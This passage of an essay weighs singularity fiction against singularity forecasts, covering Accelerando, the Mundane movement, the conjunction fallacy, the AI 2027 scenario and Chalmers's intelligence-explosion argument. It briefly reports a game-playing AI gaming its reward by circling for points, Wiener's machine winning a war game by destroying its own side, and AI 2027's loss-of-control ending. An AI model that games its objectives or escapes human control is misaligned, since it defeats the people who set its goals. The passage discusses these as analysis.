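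Stephens also thinks the book is partly about the present. He compares Economics 2.0 to financial derivatives (contracts whose value depends on the value of something else), which can seem to operate without people. If he's right, a reader could find the Vile Offspring convincing as a picture of modern finance without believing that anyone will dismantle Mercury.

Some people read the novel as a forecast. In a discussion that eamag (2026) opened on Hacker News, a site for programmers, one reader found its prophecies frightening because they were coming true. Manfred sends software agents out from his glasses to do research and run errands, and is helpless when he loses the glasses. That is an impressive prediction for a story that Stross says he wrote in 1998. But anyone judging the novel as a forecast should also count the uploaded lobsters, which the same chapter places in the 2010s, and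 the soda-can starship, which is under way by about 2030.

The post *Accelerando as a “Slow, Reasonably Nice Takeoff” Story* is more cautious. It says the novel's broad outline still feels fairly reasonable, and it approves of Stross not trying to bring about a political outcome. But it counts his aim of telling a story that humans could understand as a bias. That bias is large, because if the most likely future has no room for people like the Macxes, a novelist has a strong reason to write about a less likely one.

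### Was science fiction going blind?

In August 2004, before *Accelerando* came out as a book, *Popular Science* ran *Is Science Fiction About to Go Blind?*, an article about Stross and his frequent co-author Cory Doctorow. The reporter thought the genre was having a crisis of confidence. Most recent stories were fantasy, alternate history or space opera set so far ahead that their authors didn't have to explain how we got there. Only a small group was trying to imagine the next few decades. Stross compared the future to a fogbank that we were entering very fast.

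It's doubtful how much of this the singularity caused. The article also cites the anthropologist Judith Berman, who surveyed stories published in 1999 and found many of them nostalgic and wary of new technology. Writers who dislike the future have a reason not to write about it, even if they can imagine it clearly.

The reporter also looked into the lobsters. Stross had got the idea from scientists in San Diego, who had built an electronic version of 14 nerve cells that control part of a lobster's gut. One biologist had needed 25 years to understand those cells, and he and his colleagues needed two more to recreate them. A human brain has about seven billion times as many nerve cells. Henry Abarbanel, a physicist on the team, was nevertheless sure that somebody would manage to upload a person, whether in five years, ten or 500.

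A real experiment and a physicist who doesn't dismiss the idea are enough to make an uploaded lobster plausible in a novel, but a range of five to 500 years is almost useless to a forecaster.

When asked whether these writers were predicting the future, Vinge borrowed the novelist Robert Heinlein's line that with a thousand monkeys, or a thousand science fiction writers, some might get it right. He also compared a good story to a simulation that runs on certain ground rules. If events later start to look like the story, its readers recognize the early symptoms. This defence of the genre is modest and sensible, and it holds even if most of the stories are wrong.

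### The Mundane rebellion

The same year, the novelist Geoff Ryman and his students at the Clarion West writing workshop wrote the Mundane Manifesto. Locus' *Geoff Ryman* (2011) describes a movement that gave up alien visitors, time travel and faster-than-light ships. The Mundanes thought that most people's future is here on Earth, and that stories about impossible escapes offer readers wish-fulfilment. When the British magazine *Interzone* planned a Mundane issue, its guidelines, which Swann quotes, also listed things that don't exist today, including nanobots, computer consciousness and human immortality, which make up most of the usual singularity story.

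Rudy Rucker, a mathematician and novelist, objected in *On Mundane SF* (Rucker, 2007) that futurism and science fiction are different activities, and that science fiction is closer to surrealism. In his view, its purpose is to shock people into seeing how odd the world is, so it doesn't much matter whether its devices are realistic. He also pointed out that science changes a lot, and that a Mundane writer in the year 1000 might have wanted everyone to stick to alchemy, the plague and the papacy.

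Julian Todd defended the movement in the comments by comparing science fiction to a museum in Bangkok, where he realized after four rooms that every statue was of the Buddha in one of three postures. He was sure that devotees could see subtle differences, but he would have liked a law making artists carve something else for one week a year. He thought science fiction had become just as repetitive, with characters always escaping the likely future by meeting aliens or downloading their brains. In his view, few writers were describing a future in which big things happen and nobody can escape them.

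Rucker conceded the point but still preferred to write escape literature and invent new kinds of Buddha. He had also assumed that his early novel *Software* was Mundane science fiction, until another commenter told him that the rules forbade copying minds into robots.

Todd makes a good argument about what fiction neglects, but it's a weak argument against the forecast. We can't use a list of things that don't exist today to predict which of them will exist in 2100, as Rucker's example of the medieval writer shows. The Mundanes were right that uploading is convenient for people who want to escape, but that doesn't mean it won't happen.

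### Doctorow's romance novels

Doctorow's *When the Singularity is More Than a Literary Device* (2005) is an interview with Ray Kurzweil for *Asimov's Science Fiction*. Kurzweil, an American inventor, is the best-known believer in a singularity after Vinge. Doctorow said he couldn't tell whether the singularity was a technical or a spiritual belief system. Its believers were supposed to look after their bodies virtuously so that they would live long enough to leave them behind.

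Doctorow had a better objection than the resemblance to religion. Kurzweil had argued that with a detailed scan of a brain and enough spare computing power, people could make a working copy of a mind. Doctorow supposed that this would rely on evolutionary programming, which works as follows:

1. A computer generates thousands of random programs.
2. It gives each one a task, such as sorting a list of numbers, and keeps those that do best.
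3. It makes slightly altered copies of the winners and repeats the process.

The second step needs a way to score the programs. It's easy to check whether a list is in order, but nobody knows how to tell which of a trillion brain models is most like a conscious mind, let alone a particular person's. Without a score, the programs mutate but don't improve. Kurzweil admitted that his earlier book had used "a sleight of hand" here. He replied that researchers would instead work out the brain one region at a time, and that they had already modelled a couple of dozen of the several hundred regions.

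This answers the objection, though it offers a research programme in place of the missing step. The objection also applies only to copying minds. A machine could be better than humans at designing machines without being conscious or resembling any human, and success at that is much easier to measure than success at copying a mind.

Doctorow, who had written several singularity stories, compared their relation to futurism with that of romance novels to love. He said they start from the same place but turn into something very different.

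Doctorow again distinguished the prediction from the fiction in Boing Boing's *The Singularity won't be heaven* (2010), a reply to the journalist Annalee Newitz. Newitz had argued that new technologies never let us transcend our problems, because they fix some things and cause trouble that nobody expected. Factories, for example, made society richer but filled Manchester with pollution. Doctorow thought this was exactly right about the singularity as a prediction, but not about the novels, because stories by Vinge, Rucker, Stross and himself were full of problems hidden inside solutions. He thought fiction mostly used the singularity as a straw man to criticize the belief that technology can cure everything.

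Newitz's argument counts against only one kind of singularity, a technological heaven. Vinge didn't predict a good outcome, and a disaster that nobody foresaw would fit his forecast well.

### Walton's complaint

Walton made the best-known attack from inside the genre in a post for Reactor (2008). When she read *Marooned in Realtime* in 1987, she thought the singularity was a terrific idea for a story, or perhaps two or three. She was astonished that Vinge claimed in the afterword to believe in it, as she found it too silly for anyone to take seriously.

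She argued mainly against extrapolation, because new inventions improve for a while and then level off. Someone in 1950 could have noticed that the top speed of travel had risen from twenty miles an hour to supersonic in a century, and concluded that we would beat the speed of light by 1983. But jets in 2008 were barely faster than those in 1950.

That's a good reason to distrust a curve, but she overstated it when she wrote that computers were only incrementally better than in 1987. The number of transistors on a chip had been doubling roughly every two years, which comes to more than a thousandfold over 21 years. She may have meant, fairly, that computers weren't a thousand times more useful, but then she was measuring something different from the people she was criticizing.

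Walton objected to the belief only because it was harming fiction. Stross had called the singularity "the turd in the punchbowl" of writing about the future, because everyone has to deal with it while politely pretending it isn't there. Walton complained that authors now had to call their work post-singularity or explain why no singularity had happened. She wanted more stories with aliens, spaceships and technology that is better than ours but still understandable. After all, writers didn't stop writing about men and women when Ursula Le Guin invented a planet whose people have a gender only once a month.

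At least one writer, Sue Lange, did feel the pressure. She wrote in *The Singularity Trap* (The Mumpsimus, 2008) that she often felt trapped in the singularity, and that even her orchard and her horse riding seemed somehow related to it. Others thought Walton was exaggerating. A commenter on Orzel's blog pointed out that writers in the 1950s and 1960s had similarly been expected to explain how the world would reach 2000 without the Americans and Soviets blowing each other up. Readers' expectations always constrain what seems realistic. The Cold War didn't ruin science fiction, even though nuclear war was at least as hard for writers to get around as a superintelligence.

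io9's *Can You Still Write Science Fiction Set In The Future?* reported that Walton repeated her case on a panel at the 2009 World Science Fiction Convention. She granted that Vinge had written excellent fiction within his constraint, as poets do with sonnets, but said that people want to write other kinds of poems too. Another panelist, Christopher Carson, complained that bookshops now stocked nothing but urban fantasy and stories about enhanced humans. Five years earlier, *Popular Science* had raised the concern that hardly anyone was writing about such things. Both were impressions, so neither is good evidence of how the singularity affected the genre.

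The panel also discussed a popular test for the singularity. If you brought Socrates to the convention, he would more or less understand what was going on, but a goldfish never would, and after a singularity we would be the goldfish. Walton replied that Socrates was an unrepresentative choice, because a random ancient Greek might have found it much harder. Her reply weakens the contrast a little, but a random Greek could still have asked questions and learned from the answers, so the goldfish is still a fair illustration of what Vinge meant by unknowable.

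### Who gets a singularity?

Robert Charles Wilson, another novelist on the panel, sometimes asked himself how the singularity would work in Darfur, the region of Sudan where war had driven millions from their homes. Goode's complaint that the singularity is about "humans" in general also applies to the novels, where the characters who experience the future are often programmers and entrepreneurs.

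The critic Marleen Barr made a feminist version of this complaint in *Creating Room For A Singularity of Our Own* (2013). She pointed out that Kurzweil discusses gender on only two of the more than 600 pages of *The Singularity Is Near*. At a 2013 symposium on the future of human evolution, two of the 34 keynote speakers were women, and there appeared to be no African or African American speakers. A television host's guests for a discussion of the subject that month were two men and a robot copy of the late novelist Philip K. Dick. Barr wanted to know whom people meant by "we" when they asked whether we would merge with machines.

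Her alternative was Lange's novella *We, Robots* (2007). Its narrator, Avey, is an egg-shaped robot who looks after a family's baby. An upgrade lets robots feel pain, and they unexpectedly start to want human lives, while the humans come to think more like robots. Lange calls this the Regularity, the opposite of the singularity. After 14 years of unpaid service, Avey wants a pad and pen to learn to draw.

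One reviewer couldn't see what was feminist about the story, since Avey has no gender. Barr replied that this was the point. Reviewers had called Avey "it", "she" and "he", which showed how quickly readers assign a gender to someone without one. The robot's role as a domestic servant is also significant, since childcare and housework rarely feature in forecasts of superintelligence.

Barr's criticism affects both kinds of believability, though not equally. A story about the future of humanity is less convincing if it leaves out most of humanity, and a forecast with the same omission will probably be wrong about how those people will live with the machines. But a book about computers can leave women out and still be right that the computers will become superintelligent. Barr herself wrote that sentient robots were certain to arrive, while many of the male novelists were less sure.

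### Stories without belief

By 2012 there were enough singularity stories for an anthology, *Digital Rapture*, edited by the novelists James Patrick Kelly and John Kessel. Pawel Frelik reviewed it for the Los Angeles Review of Books, along with *The Rapture of the Nerds*, a comic novel by Doctorow and Stross. He pointed out that Vinge's wall creates a problem for hard science fiction, which gets its authority from careful extrapolation. If nobody can extrapolate past the singularity, any vision of what lies beyond it is as good as any other.

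He also thought that very few of the stories in the anthology felt alien. Stross's "Nightfall", which became a chapter of *Accelerando*, was one exception. Authors had to make the new world both strange and comprehensible, and they usually favored making it comprehensible. He wondered whether the thin characters in *The Rapture of the Nerds* were deliberate, since people who can adjust their personalities with a slider may have little inner conflict left to write about.

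In *Welcome Our Robot Overlords!*, Kelly (2016) describes a long-standing disagreement with Kessel, co-editor of the anthology, who remained sceptical that digital successors would soon replace us. They could still choose the stories together because they only had to judge whether each one worked as fiction.

Damien Broderick was closer to Vinge. Broderick (2012) imagined progress as a series of S-shaped curves, each taking over as the last one flattens. He thought the result might simply be opaque to us, with no disaster we could recognize and regret in advance. He also knew that confident extrapolation could go badly wrong. In 1961 the rocket engineer and novelist G. Harry Stine published an article called "Science Fiction is Too Conservative", whose projections turned out to be wildly optimistic. When Broderick asked him about it in 1996, Stine replied that science fiction was still too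 conservative.

In *The Singularity*, the novelist Terry Bisson wrote that the great change was already over. His mother grew up in a Kentucky town that people reached by steamboat, and lived to take a phone call from Thailand. He thought everything since then was refinement, and that computers would never tell us anything we hadn't told them to tell us. His account of the twentieth century is lovely and reasonable, but AlphaZero's chess is already a counterexample to his forecast about computers.

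When *Accelerando* came out, Stross said in an interview quoted in HiLobrow's *HADRON AGE SF (42)* that we could take mature nanotechnology as a given by the late twenty-first century, and that he saw no real practical obstacle to connecting brains directly to computers. By 2011 he was arguing publicly against the singularity as a forecast. Readers who had found the Macxes convincing had no reason to stop, since the novel itself hadn't changed.

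## Does resemblance to an old story count against a prediction?

People who call the singularity an old robot story usually mean it as a reason for disbelief, but they seldom spell out the inference. It seems to go like this:

1. The singularity closely resembles stories that people told long before anyone could build a thinking machine.
2. Predictions that closely resemble old stories are usually false.
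3. So the singularity is probably false.

The first premise is mostly true, since Campbell's "The Last Evolution" already had nearly all the parts in 1932. The argument therefore depends on the second premise, which critics rarely defend.

Journeys to the Moon are an awkward case for anyone who dismisses a prediction because it resembles an old story. Lucian of Samosata described a ship's voyage there in a second-century satire, and Jules Verne wrote in 1865 about three men fired towards it from an enormous gun. By the 1950s, this was one of the most worn plots in science fiction. *Echoes of myth and magic in the language of Artificial Intelligence* (Musa Giuliano, 2020) quotes the editor Ben Bova as saying that most of the men who walked on the Moon traced their careers back to early reading in science fiction. The prediction came true despite its resemblance to these stories, because whether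 a rocket can reach the Moon depends on things like fuel and thrust.

One success doesn't refute a claim about what usually happens, but nobody has a fair count of the failures. *The Singularity Isn't Simple!* (Grout, 2018) lists tablet computers, automatic doors and computers that people talk to among the *Star Trek* inventions that came true, and warp drive, transporters and colonies on other planets among those that haven't. The proportion that came true depends heavily on which inventions one chooses to list. Still, most imaginary technology probably never arrives, so if all you knew about a prediction was that it came from a novel, that would be a reason to doubt it. Its origin matters much less once you have other evidence.

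### The genetic fallacy and the stopped clock

The German chemist August Kekulé said that he worked out the ring shape of the benzene molecule after dreaming of a snake that seized its own tail. The dream was not evidence for the ring, but chemists accepted the ring because it explained how benzene reacts, and X-rays later confirmed it. Anyone who rejected the ring because it came from a dream would have committed the genetic fallacy.

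Origins do matter when they were your only reason for a belief. Suppose you think it's three o'clock because you looked at the clock on the wall, and then you learn that the clock stopped last week. It may still be three o'clock, but you no longer have a reason to think so. Philosophers call this kind of reasoning a debunking argument, and it gives critics of the singularity a better case:

1. Many people believe in the singularity, including some very good engineers.
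2. Robot stories have made the idea so familiar and exciting that many of them would believe it whether or not it was true.
3. So their belief is weak evidence that it's true.

An engineer's belief in a prediction is weaker evidence for it if exciting stories make her more likely to believe false predictions. As a made-up example, suppose that 20 of 100 predictions are true, and that she believes 60% of the true ones and 10% of the false ones. She then believes 12 true predictions and 8 false ones, so a prediction she believes has a 60% chance of being true. If exciting stories lead her to believe 50% of the false ones instead of 10%, she believes 12 true predictions and 40 false ones, and her belief raises the chance only from 20% to 23%. If she believes true and false predictions equally often, the chance stays at 20%.

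The probability doesn't fall below 20%, though, because a debunking argument can at most make a belief worthless as evidence. It can't make the belief evidence for the opposite. Direct evidence also keeps its full weight. Suppose an experiment on self-improving software gives a result that is four times as likely if the prediction is true as if it's false. That result raises a 20% chance to 50%, even if the experimenters grew up reading robot stories.

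The debunking argument matters most to people who can't assess the direct evidence and have to trust experts. Fisher and Severini argue that experts' disagreements about the long-term future of AI come less from technical knowledge than from metaphors and assumptions about how history works. Their examples include Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind current AI, who left Google over his fears about the technology. Hinton attributes the difference between optimists and pessimists mainly to mood, and said he worries because he is "mildly depressed".

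If that's right, an expert's general confidence about the future is weaker evidence than their measurements. A sceptic's disbelief is weak evidence too, because someone who has seen many silly films about robots may dismiss the singularity whether or not it's coming.

### Why a detailed story seems likely

A good story also adds detail, which can make an event seem more likely even though it makes the event less likely. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated this in experiments published in 1983. They relied on the conjunction rule, under which the probability of two events both happening can't be higher than the probability of either one.

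In their most famous experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a woman named Linda, who was 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She had studied philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. They asked 142 undergraduates whether it was more probable that Linda was a bank teller, or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so the second can't be more probable, but 85% of the students chose it.

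Tversky and Kahneman checked whether the students had taken "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who isn't a feminist. They had 119 other students rate the probability of each description on a nine-point scale, a format that gave no reason for that reading, and 82% still rated the feminist bank teller higher. Training helped a good deal, as 36% of 64 graduate students who had taken several statistics courses made the mistake on this version.

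They then tested forecasts. In 1982 they asked 245 undergraduates, and 115 people at an international forecasting congress in Istanbul, to estimate the chances of various events in 1983. Most of the people at the congress were professional analysts. Some participants saw only an outcome, and others saw the outcome together with a possible cause.

| Who estimated | Outcome | Average estimate | Outcome with a possible cause | Average estimate |
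|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | A flood in North America drowns more than 1,000 people | 2.2% | An earthquake in California causes such a flood | 3.1% |
| Forecasters | The US and the Soviet Union suspend diplomatic relations | 0.14% | Russia invades Poland, and they suspend relations | 0.47% |
| Forecasters | US oil consumption falls 30% | 0.22% | Oil prices rise dramatically, and consumption falls 30% | 0.36% |

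Forecasters who were asked about an invasion and a diplomatic break together gave an estimate more than three times as high as those asked about a break alone, even though a break could also happen without an invasion. No forecaster saw both questions, so none was individually inconsistent. Mentioning the invasion may also have reminded some of them of a danger that the others had overlooked, and it's sensible to raise an estimate after a good reminder. But the question about a break alone covered every route to one, including an invasion, and professional forecasters should have thought of that route.

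Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI risk, applies this to futurists in *Conjunction Fallacy*, asking readers to count the details in their favourite futurist's predictions. If a scenario has ten steps and each has a 90% chance of following from the last, the whole scenario has only a 35% chance. Because each step seems likely, the whole scenario seems much more likely than it is. Tversky and Kahneman also warned that people underestimate the chance of failure when it can happen in many unlikely ways, and a singularity could fail to arrive for many ordinary reasons.

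By the conjunction rule, however, the plain prediction that machines will surpass us is at least as likely as any story that adds details to it. Anyone who thinks there's a 5% chance that machines will surpass us and then revolt has to accept at least a 5% chance that they will surpass us. A critic who finds robot armies ridiculous may still have to take the plain prediction seriously. Vinge's prediction also doesn't require all four of his routes, because any one of them would be enough.

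Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. 65% gave a higher figure for the second group, although it is part of the first. When the question was how many of 100 men fitted each description, only 25% made this mistake. A reader of forecasts can count cases in a similar way, by imagining 100 futures and asking how many contain superintelligent machines, and how many of those also contain a revolt.

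### Good stories and dull futures

*Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) describes a related problem, which Bostrom called good-story bias. If films and novels shape our sense of which futures are realistic, we will overestimate the probability of those that make good stories. He suggested that films rarely show humanity going extinct suddenly, without warning and without another civilization taking over. This may be much more probable than an invasion of robot warriors that human heroes defeat, but it would be less entertaining to watch.

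Bostrom suggested giving more credence to boring futures and less to dramatic ones. That counts against the robot revolt, and probably to some extent against any singularity that arrives within the reader's lifetime. But it counts equally against the story in which the machines attack and we beat them. The boring futures include one in which chips gradually stop improving and one in which everybody dies without a fight. Bostrom thought correcting for the bias might even raise the total risk of a catastrophe.

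He asked readers to suppose that fiction shapes our intuitions, but he didn't measure the bias, and he described the evidence on how people misjudge risks as ambiguous. So his idea is a reasonable guess about human psychology, but nobody can use it to calculate how much to discount a forecast.

Yudkowsky took the point further in a 2007 essay on what he called generalizing from fictional evidence. He complained that when he brought up advanced AI, people immediately asked whether he meant something like *The Terminator* or *The Matrix*. They didn't believe the films were true, he said, but they treated them as history. If someone suggested building a very clever machine, they would reply that this had led to nuclear war in *The Terminator*.

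He also thought that stories are badly suited to forecasting because a novelist has to choose one outcome, while a forecaster can give one outcome 60% and another 40%. When people start from a particular film, they argue about who would win the war and never ask what other kinds of machine are possible.

Yudkowsky had himself treated fiction as evidence. Someone had argued that Vinge didn't expect brain-computer interfaces to increase intelligence much, because Tunç Blumenthal, the most advanced traveller in Vinge's novel *Marooned in Realtime*, isn't especially powerful. Yudkowsky indignantly replied that Blumenthal had lost most of his hardware, then realized he was defending the abilities of a fictional character.

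Fiction can still be useful for finding an argument, as long as the argument can stand without it. Musa Giuliano points out that Yudkowsky credited a Greg Egan novel with starting him on one of his proposals for making AI safe. The mathematician Norbert Wiener is a better example. In 1964 he took a warning about machines from "The Monkey's Paw", a story in which a family uses a magic paw to wish for £200 and gets it as compensation for their son's death. Wiener thought a learning machine would be as literal as the paw. If you told it to win a war game, it would win by the rules you gave it, even if that meant wiping out your own side.

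Wiener's reasoning doesn't depend on the story of the monkey's paw, which is no evidence for it. Programmers have since run into the problem he described many times. In 2016, for example, OpenAI trained a program to score points in a boat-racing game, and the boat went round in circles hitting the same targets instead of finishing the race.

The story of the golem, a man made of clay, may resemble the forecast partly because storytellers were already worrying about technology. Musa Giuliano cites Brian Lancaster, who has written on Jewish mysticism, for the claim that the golem in early stories was not a servant and posed no danger of getting out of control. On Lancaster's account, those parts were added later, as attitudes to science changed.

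### The Rapture for nerds

The most popular version of the comparison is religious. Some Christians expect a Rapture, in which believers rise to heaven and leave everyone else behind. Most people trace "the Rapture for nerds", a joke about the singularity, to Ken MacLeod's novel *The Cassini Division* (1998), though in the novel the superhuman minds are real and have taken over Jupiter.

The scholar Robert Geraci made the case more carefully, arguing that what he calls Apocalyptic AI took its categories from Jewish and Christian visions of the end of the world, including escape from the body into a new one. Leaving aside fundamentalist theologians, he called popular writers on robotics and AI "the most influential spokespeople for apocalyptic theology in the Western world". When he visited the Robotics Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, science fiction came up in nearly every conversation,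 although few researchers there thought their work came directly from it.

That is decent evidence that stories and religious hopes influence people in the field. It supports the debunking argument but doesn't show whether the machines will work. Musa Giuliano accepts most of Geraci's parallels but still thinks that calling the singularity "the rapture of the geeks" is mainly a way to avoid thinking about it.

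The charge of religious thinking is stronger when the argument itself includes something like providence. Kurzweil describes the singularity as our "destiny" and growing order as the purpose of technological change. When a documentary maker asked him whether God exists, he replied "Not yet". Fisher and Severini list several critics who accuse him of arguing like a religious thinker, including Bostrom, who takes superintelligence very seriously. Anyone who doubts that the universe has a purpose can reject that part of Kurzweil's case without committing the genetic fallacy.

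A better objection addresses Kurzweil's evidence, a list of milestones that come closer and closer together. Language appeared 1,400 generations ago, writing 200, the printing press 20 and the computer about two. HP LaLancette, a critic of the movement, parodied this method by using it to prove that the universe is turning into a toilet brush. In the parody, life on Earth appeared ten billion years after the Big Bang, the digestive tract 2.75 billion years later, and the sphincter 575 million years after that. Whoever draws up such a list can choose milestones that get closer together, and this objection would hold even if Kurzweil's conclusion had no religious overtones.

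In Hanson's 1998 symposium, Brin compared the singularity with other secular hopes, which he grouped as "techno-transcendentalism". He noticed that they often came with contempt for contemporary society and a belief that clever people could find salvation outside it. We know how some of his examples turned out. Enthusiasts in the 1950s promised nuclear power too cheap to meter. The reactors worked and now supply roughly a tenth of the world's electricity, but it isn't free. That precedent is a reason to be more sceptical about the promised salvation than about whether the technology will work.

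In *More Everything Forever* (2025), Adam Becker, a science writer who trained as an astrophysicist, treats the singularity as part of an ideology of technological salvation that is popular among Silicon Valley billionaires. He argues that this ideology reduces social problems to technical ones, promises an escape from every limit, including death, and makes the endless growth of the billionaires' companies look like a moral duty.

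This is another debunking argument, and a pretty good one. People who sell AI would profit from a belief in its limitless future even if the belief were false, so their enthusiasm should count for little. The argument is much weaker against someone like Hinton, who left a senior job to warn people. Becker also argues that exponential trends come to an end. That is a claim about the world, so its strength doesn't depend on whether believers in the singularity stand to profit.

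### Dvorsky and Naam

In 2014 the futurist George Dvorsky took offence at Sofge's essay, which he summarized as calling the singularity a faith-based initiative infused with science fiction. He challenged Ramez Naam, whom Sofge had quoted as a sceptic, to a debate, which io9 published as Dvorsky and Naam's *Is It Time to Give Up on the Singularity?*

Dvorsky began with two objections to Sofge. He wrote that speculative fiction has predictive power and that technology really might escape our understanding and control. The first objection is weak because people remember the predictions that came true, such as tablet computers, and forget the ones that didn't, such as transporters. The second is the important one, and the debate soon turned to it.

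Naam was less sceptical than Sofge's essay had suggested. He was certain that smarter-than-human machines were possible in principle, but thought they were much harder to build and further away than enthusiasts believed. He objected mostly to the word "singularity", because a machine twice as clever as a person couldn't simply make itself infinitely clever. He also thought the word had acquired a quasi-religious aura that led to sloppy thinking, with people dismissing climate change, poverty or their own bad health because they expected a singularity to fix these problems.

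Dvorsky replied that the idea was for machine abilities to go from almost nothing to very high in a fairly short time, not to infinity, and he was undecided even about that. But he thought that large numbers of powerful programs with narrow skills could be dangerous even if none resembled a human mind. Naam answered that many computing problems get so much harder as they grow that exponentially faster computers yield only steady progress. He added that corporations are already superhuman in some ways and haven't run away from us.

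By the end, Dvorsky agreed that it was time to retire the word "singularity" and suggested "Machine Intelligence Explosion" as one replacement. The two still disagreed about how well people could defend themselves against dangerous AI, but neither was relying on the plot of a story any more, and their argument no longer depended on whether the idea was a faith.

### *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a prediction written as a story. It describes month by month how AI systems begin to automate AI research and soon surpass humans. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and Eli Lifland, who has an excellent record in forecasting competitions, wrote the content with Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean. They first ran more than a dozen tabletop exercises with hundreds of people. The blogger Scott Alexander then rewrote the content in what they call "an engaging style".

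The scenario has two endings. In one, international competition leads to a catastrophic loss of control, and in the other, coordinated action slows development and averts the immediate disaster. It is a little unclear how literally to take the scenario. In their introduction, which Manuel reposted on the Effective Altruism Forum, the authors describe it as their best guess, but according to the encyclopedia entry *AI Futures Project*, they intended the two narratives as planning tools and not as literal forecasts.

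Kokotajlo explained why *AI 2027* is written as a story on a podcast from Lawfare, a publication on law and national security. He said that superintelligence would probably look crazy, with a lot happening very fast, and that very few people were thinking it through using "actual concrete stories". Such stories are useful because a writer who has to fill in each month will discover gaps and contradictions that he could miss by giving only a date. Somebody who only predicts human-level AI in 2027 doesn't have to say what governments would do about it, or what the machines would work on first. A review on the forum LessWrong, also titled *AI 2027*, praises the scenario for offering far more detail and supporting evidence than a bare timeline.

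Every extra detail makes the whole scenario less likely, but the conjunction experiments suggest that it may also make the scenario more convincing. Some critics thought that the story made disaster seem inevitable and obscured how much people could do to prevent it, and that the authors' credentials added to the effect. The blogger titotal found faults in the timeline model behind the scenario and argued that the work as a whole gave a dangerous illusion of certainty. Inference Magazine's review, *AI 2027*, recommends reading the scenario both as a step-by-step forecast and as speculative fiction that tries to win readers over to its authors' "millenarian thought".

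Unlike most speculative fiction, *AI 2027* contains many figures that anyone can check. In AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own predictions for 2025 and found that progress across the quantitative measures had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that pace, an event that the scenario placed in April 2027, two years after publication, would happen in May 2028, about three years after publication.

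Individual results varied a good deal around the average. AI companies' revenue, for example, was ahead of the scenario. The authors had most trouble with uplift, meaning how much AI tools speed up people's work. A team member later explained in a comment on the AI Futures Project blog that their figure for early 2025 was too high, because they wrote the scenario before a study by the research group METR found that AI tools were slowing some programmers down. Correcting the starting point made progress over the year look worse than it had been, so the grade was arguably too harsh.

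The forecasters graded their own prediction, but their method showed that they had expected faster progress than occurred, and they published the result. The prediction got the direction right and the pace wrong by about a third. That is more accurate than most stories about the near future, and a sceptic who dismissed the prediction because it read like a novel would have missed this.

However, the grade doesn't cover the superintelligence, the loss of control or the rescue, which come later in the scenario. Revenue and benchmark scores for 2025 could rise much as predicted without AI ever taking over AI research, let alone the world. Von Foerster's formula also matched the population for decades after its mechanism had failed. The good-story bias is probably strongest in the later chapters, but their events are dated as well, so they can be checked too.

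## Could machines that improve themselves set off runaway growth?

The later chapters of *AI 2027* depend on AI systems taking over AI research, which is Good's 1965 argument with dates added. Good made the argument in a few lines, and philosophers mostly ignored it for 45 years. Then the philosopher David Chalmers broke it into premises in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), so that anyone who rejects the conclusion can say which step they reject. He cited a fictional version of the idea, Campbell's "The Last Evolution", in a footnote, but his argument doesn't depend on the story.

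### Chalmers's premises

Chalmers uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the cleverest human. "AI++" is at least as far beyond the cleverest human as that person is beyond a mouse. His argument goes like this:

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
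4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

Each line also includes the condition "absent defeaters", where a defeater is anything that stops people or machines from using their ability to create intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a ban or a lack of interest. "Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" within decades, so Chalmers claimed much less than Vinge. He said he would be surprised by human-level AI within thirty years, though he thought it more likely than not before 2100.

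Chalmers gives two arguments for the first premise. First, the brain seems to be a machine, in the sense that its parts follow physical laws, so people should eventually be able to simulate one closely enough to get intelligent behaviour. Second, evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who can plan ahead, should be able to do it faster. Some philosophers reply that a simulated brain wouldn't really understand anything. Chalmers avoids this objection by judging intelligence only by what a system does. That is reasonable here, because a machine that designed better machines without understanding them would still start the explosion.

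The second premise depends on whether people can easily improve the method that produced the first AI. Some methods can't be improved in a way that yields greater intelligence. In Chalmers's example, having better sex doesn't produce cleverer babies. Similarly, a more accurate brain simulation only reproduces the same brain more closely. But programmers can nearly always improve a program, and they can improve a learning algorithm or train it for longer. Today's leading systems come from machine learning, so this premise looks safer now than it did in 2010.

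The third premise is Good's. If the first AI+ is 10% more intelligent than its designer, and each machine can design another 10% more intelligent than itself, intelligence passes 100 times its starting level in 49 generations. This assumes that a gain in intelligence always brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems, which Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis. He also describes how it could fail. If a 10% gain led to a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on, the total improvement would never exceed about 21%.

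The argument for runaway growth doesn't depend on intelligence being a single measurable thing. Chalmers restates it for any ability that a system can use to produce more of the same ability, such as programming. The explosion would then be in programming ability, and it would matter more widely only if better programmers could also build systems that were better at other things, such as science or military command. He thought they probably could, but he called the strength of that connection an open question.

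The premises don't specify how long a generation takes. If the machines also get faster, successive generations might take two years, then one year, then six months, and so on, so that infinitely many fit into four years. Chalmers accepts that physics rules this out, but he sees little reason to think that human brains are anywhere near the physical limit.

### The same argument as an equation

Economists who study the question usually drop the generations and write down a growth rate. Let A be the level of AI, measured by how much research it can do, and let E be the total research effort. A simple model is

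growth rate of A = E^λ × A^(−β)

The exponent λ measures how much extra research effort speeds up progress. If λ is 0.6, doubling the effort speeds up progress by about 50%. The exponent β measures how much progress slows as ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, each doubling of A cuts the speed of progress by about 30% for the same effort.

While people do the research, research effort E depends on how many researchers companies hire. If AI does all the research, better AI means more research effort, so E equals A. The growth rate of A is then A^(λ−β). If s = λ − β, then dA/dt = A^(1+s). Starting from A = 1, the solution is A = (1 − st)^(−1/s), or e^t when s = 0.

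| Year | s = 0.2 | s = 0 | s = −0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 3.1 | 2.7 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 13 | 7.4 | 5.4 |
| 3 | 98 | 20 | 10 |
| 4 | 3,125 | 55 | 19 |
| 5 | no value | 148 | 32 |

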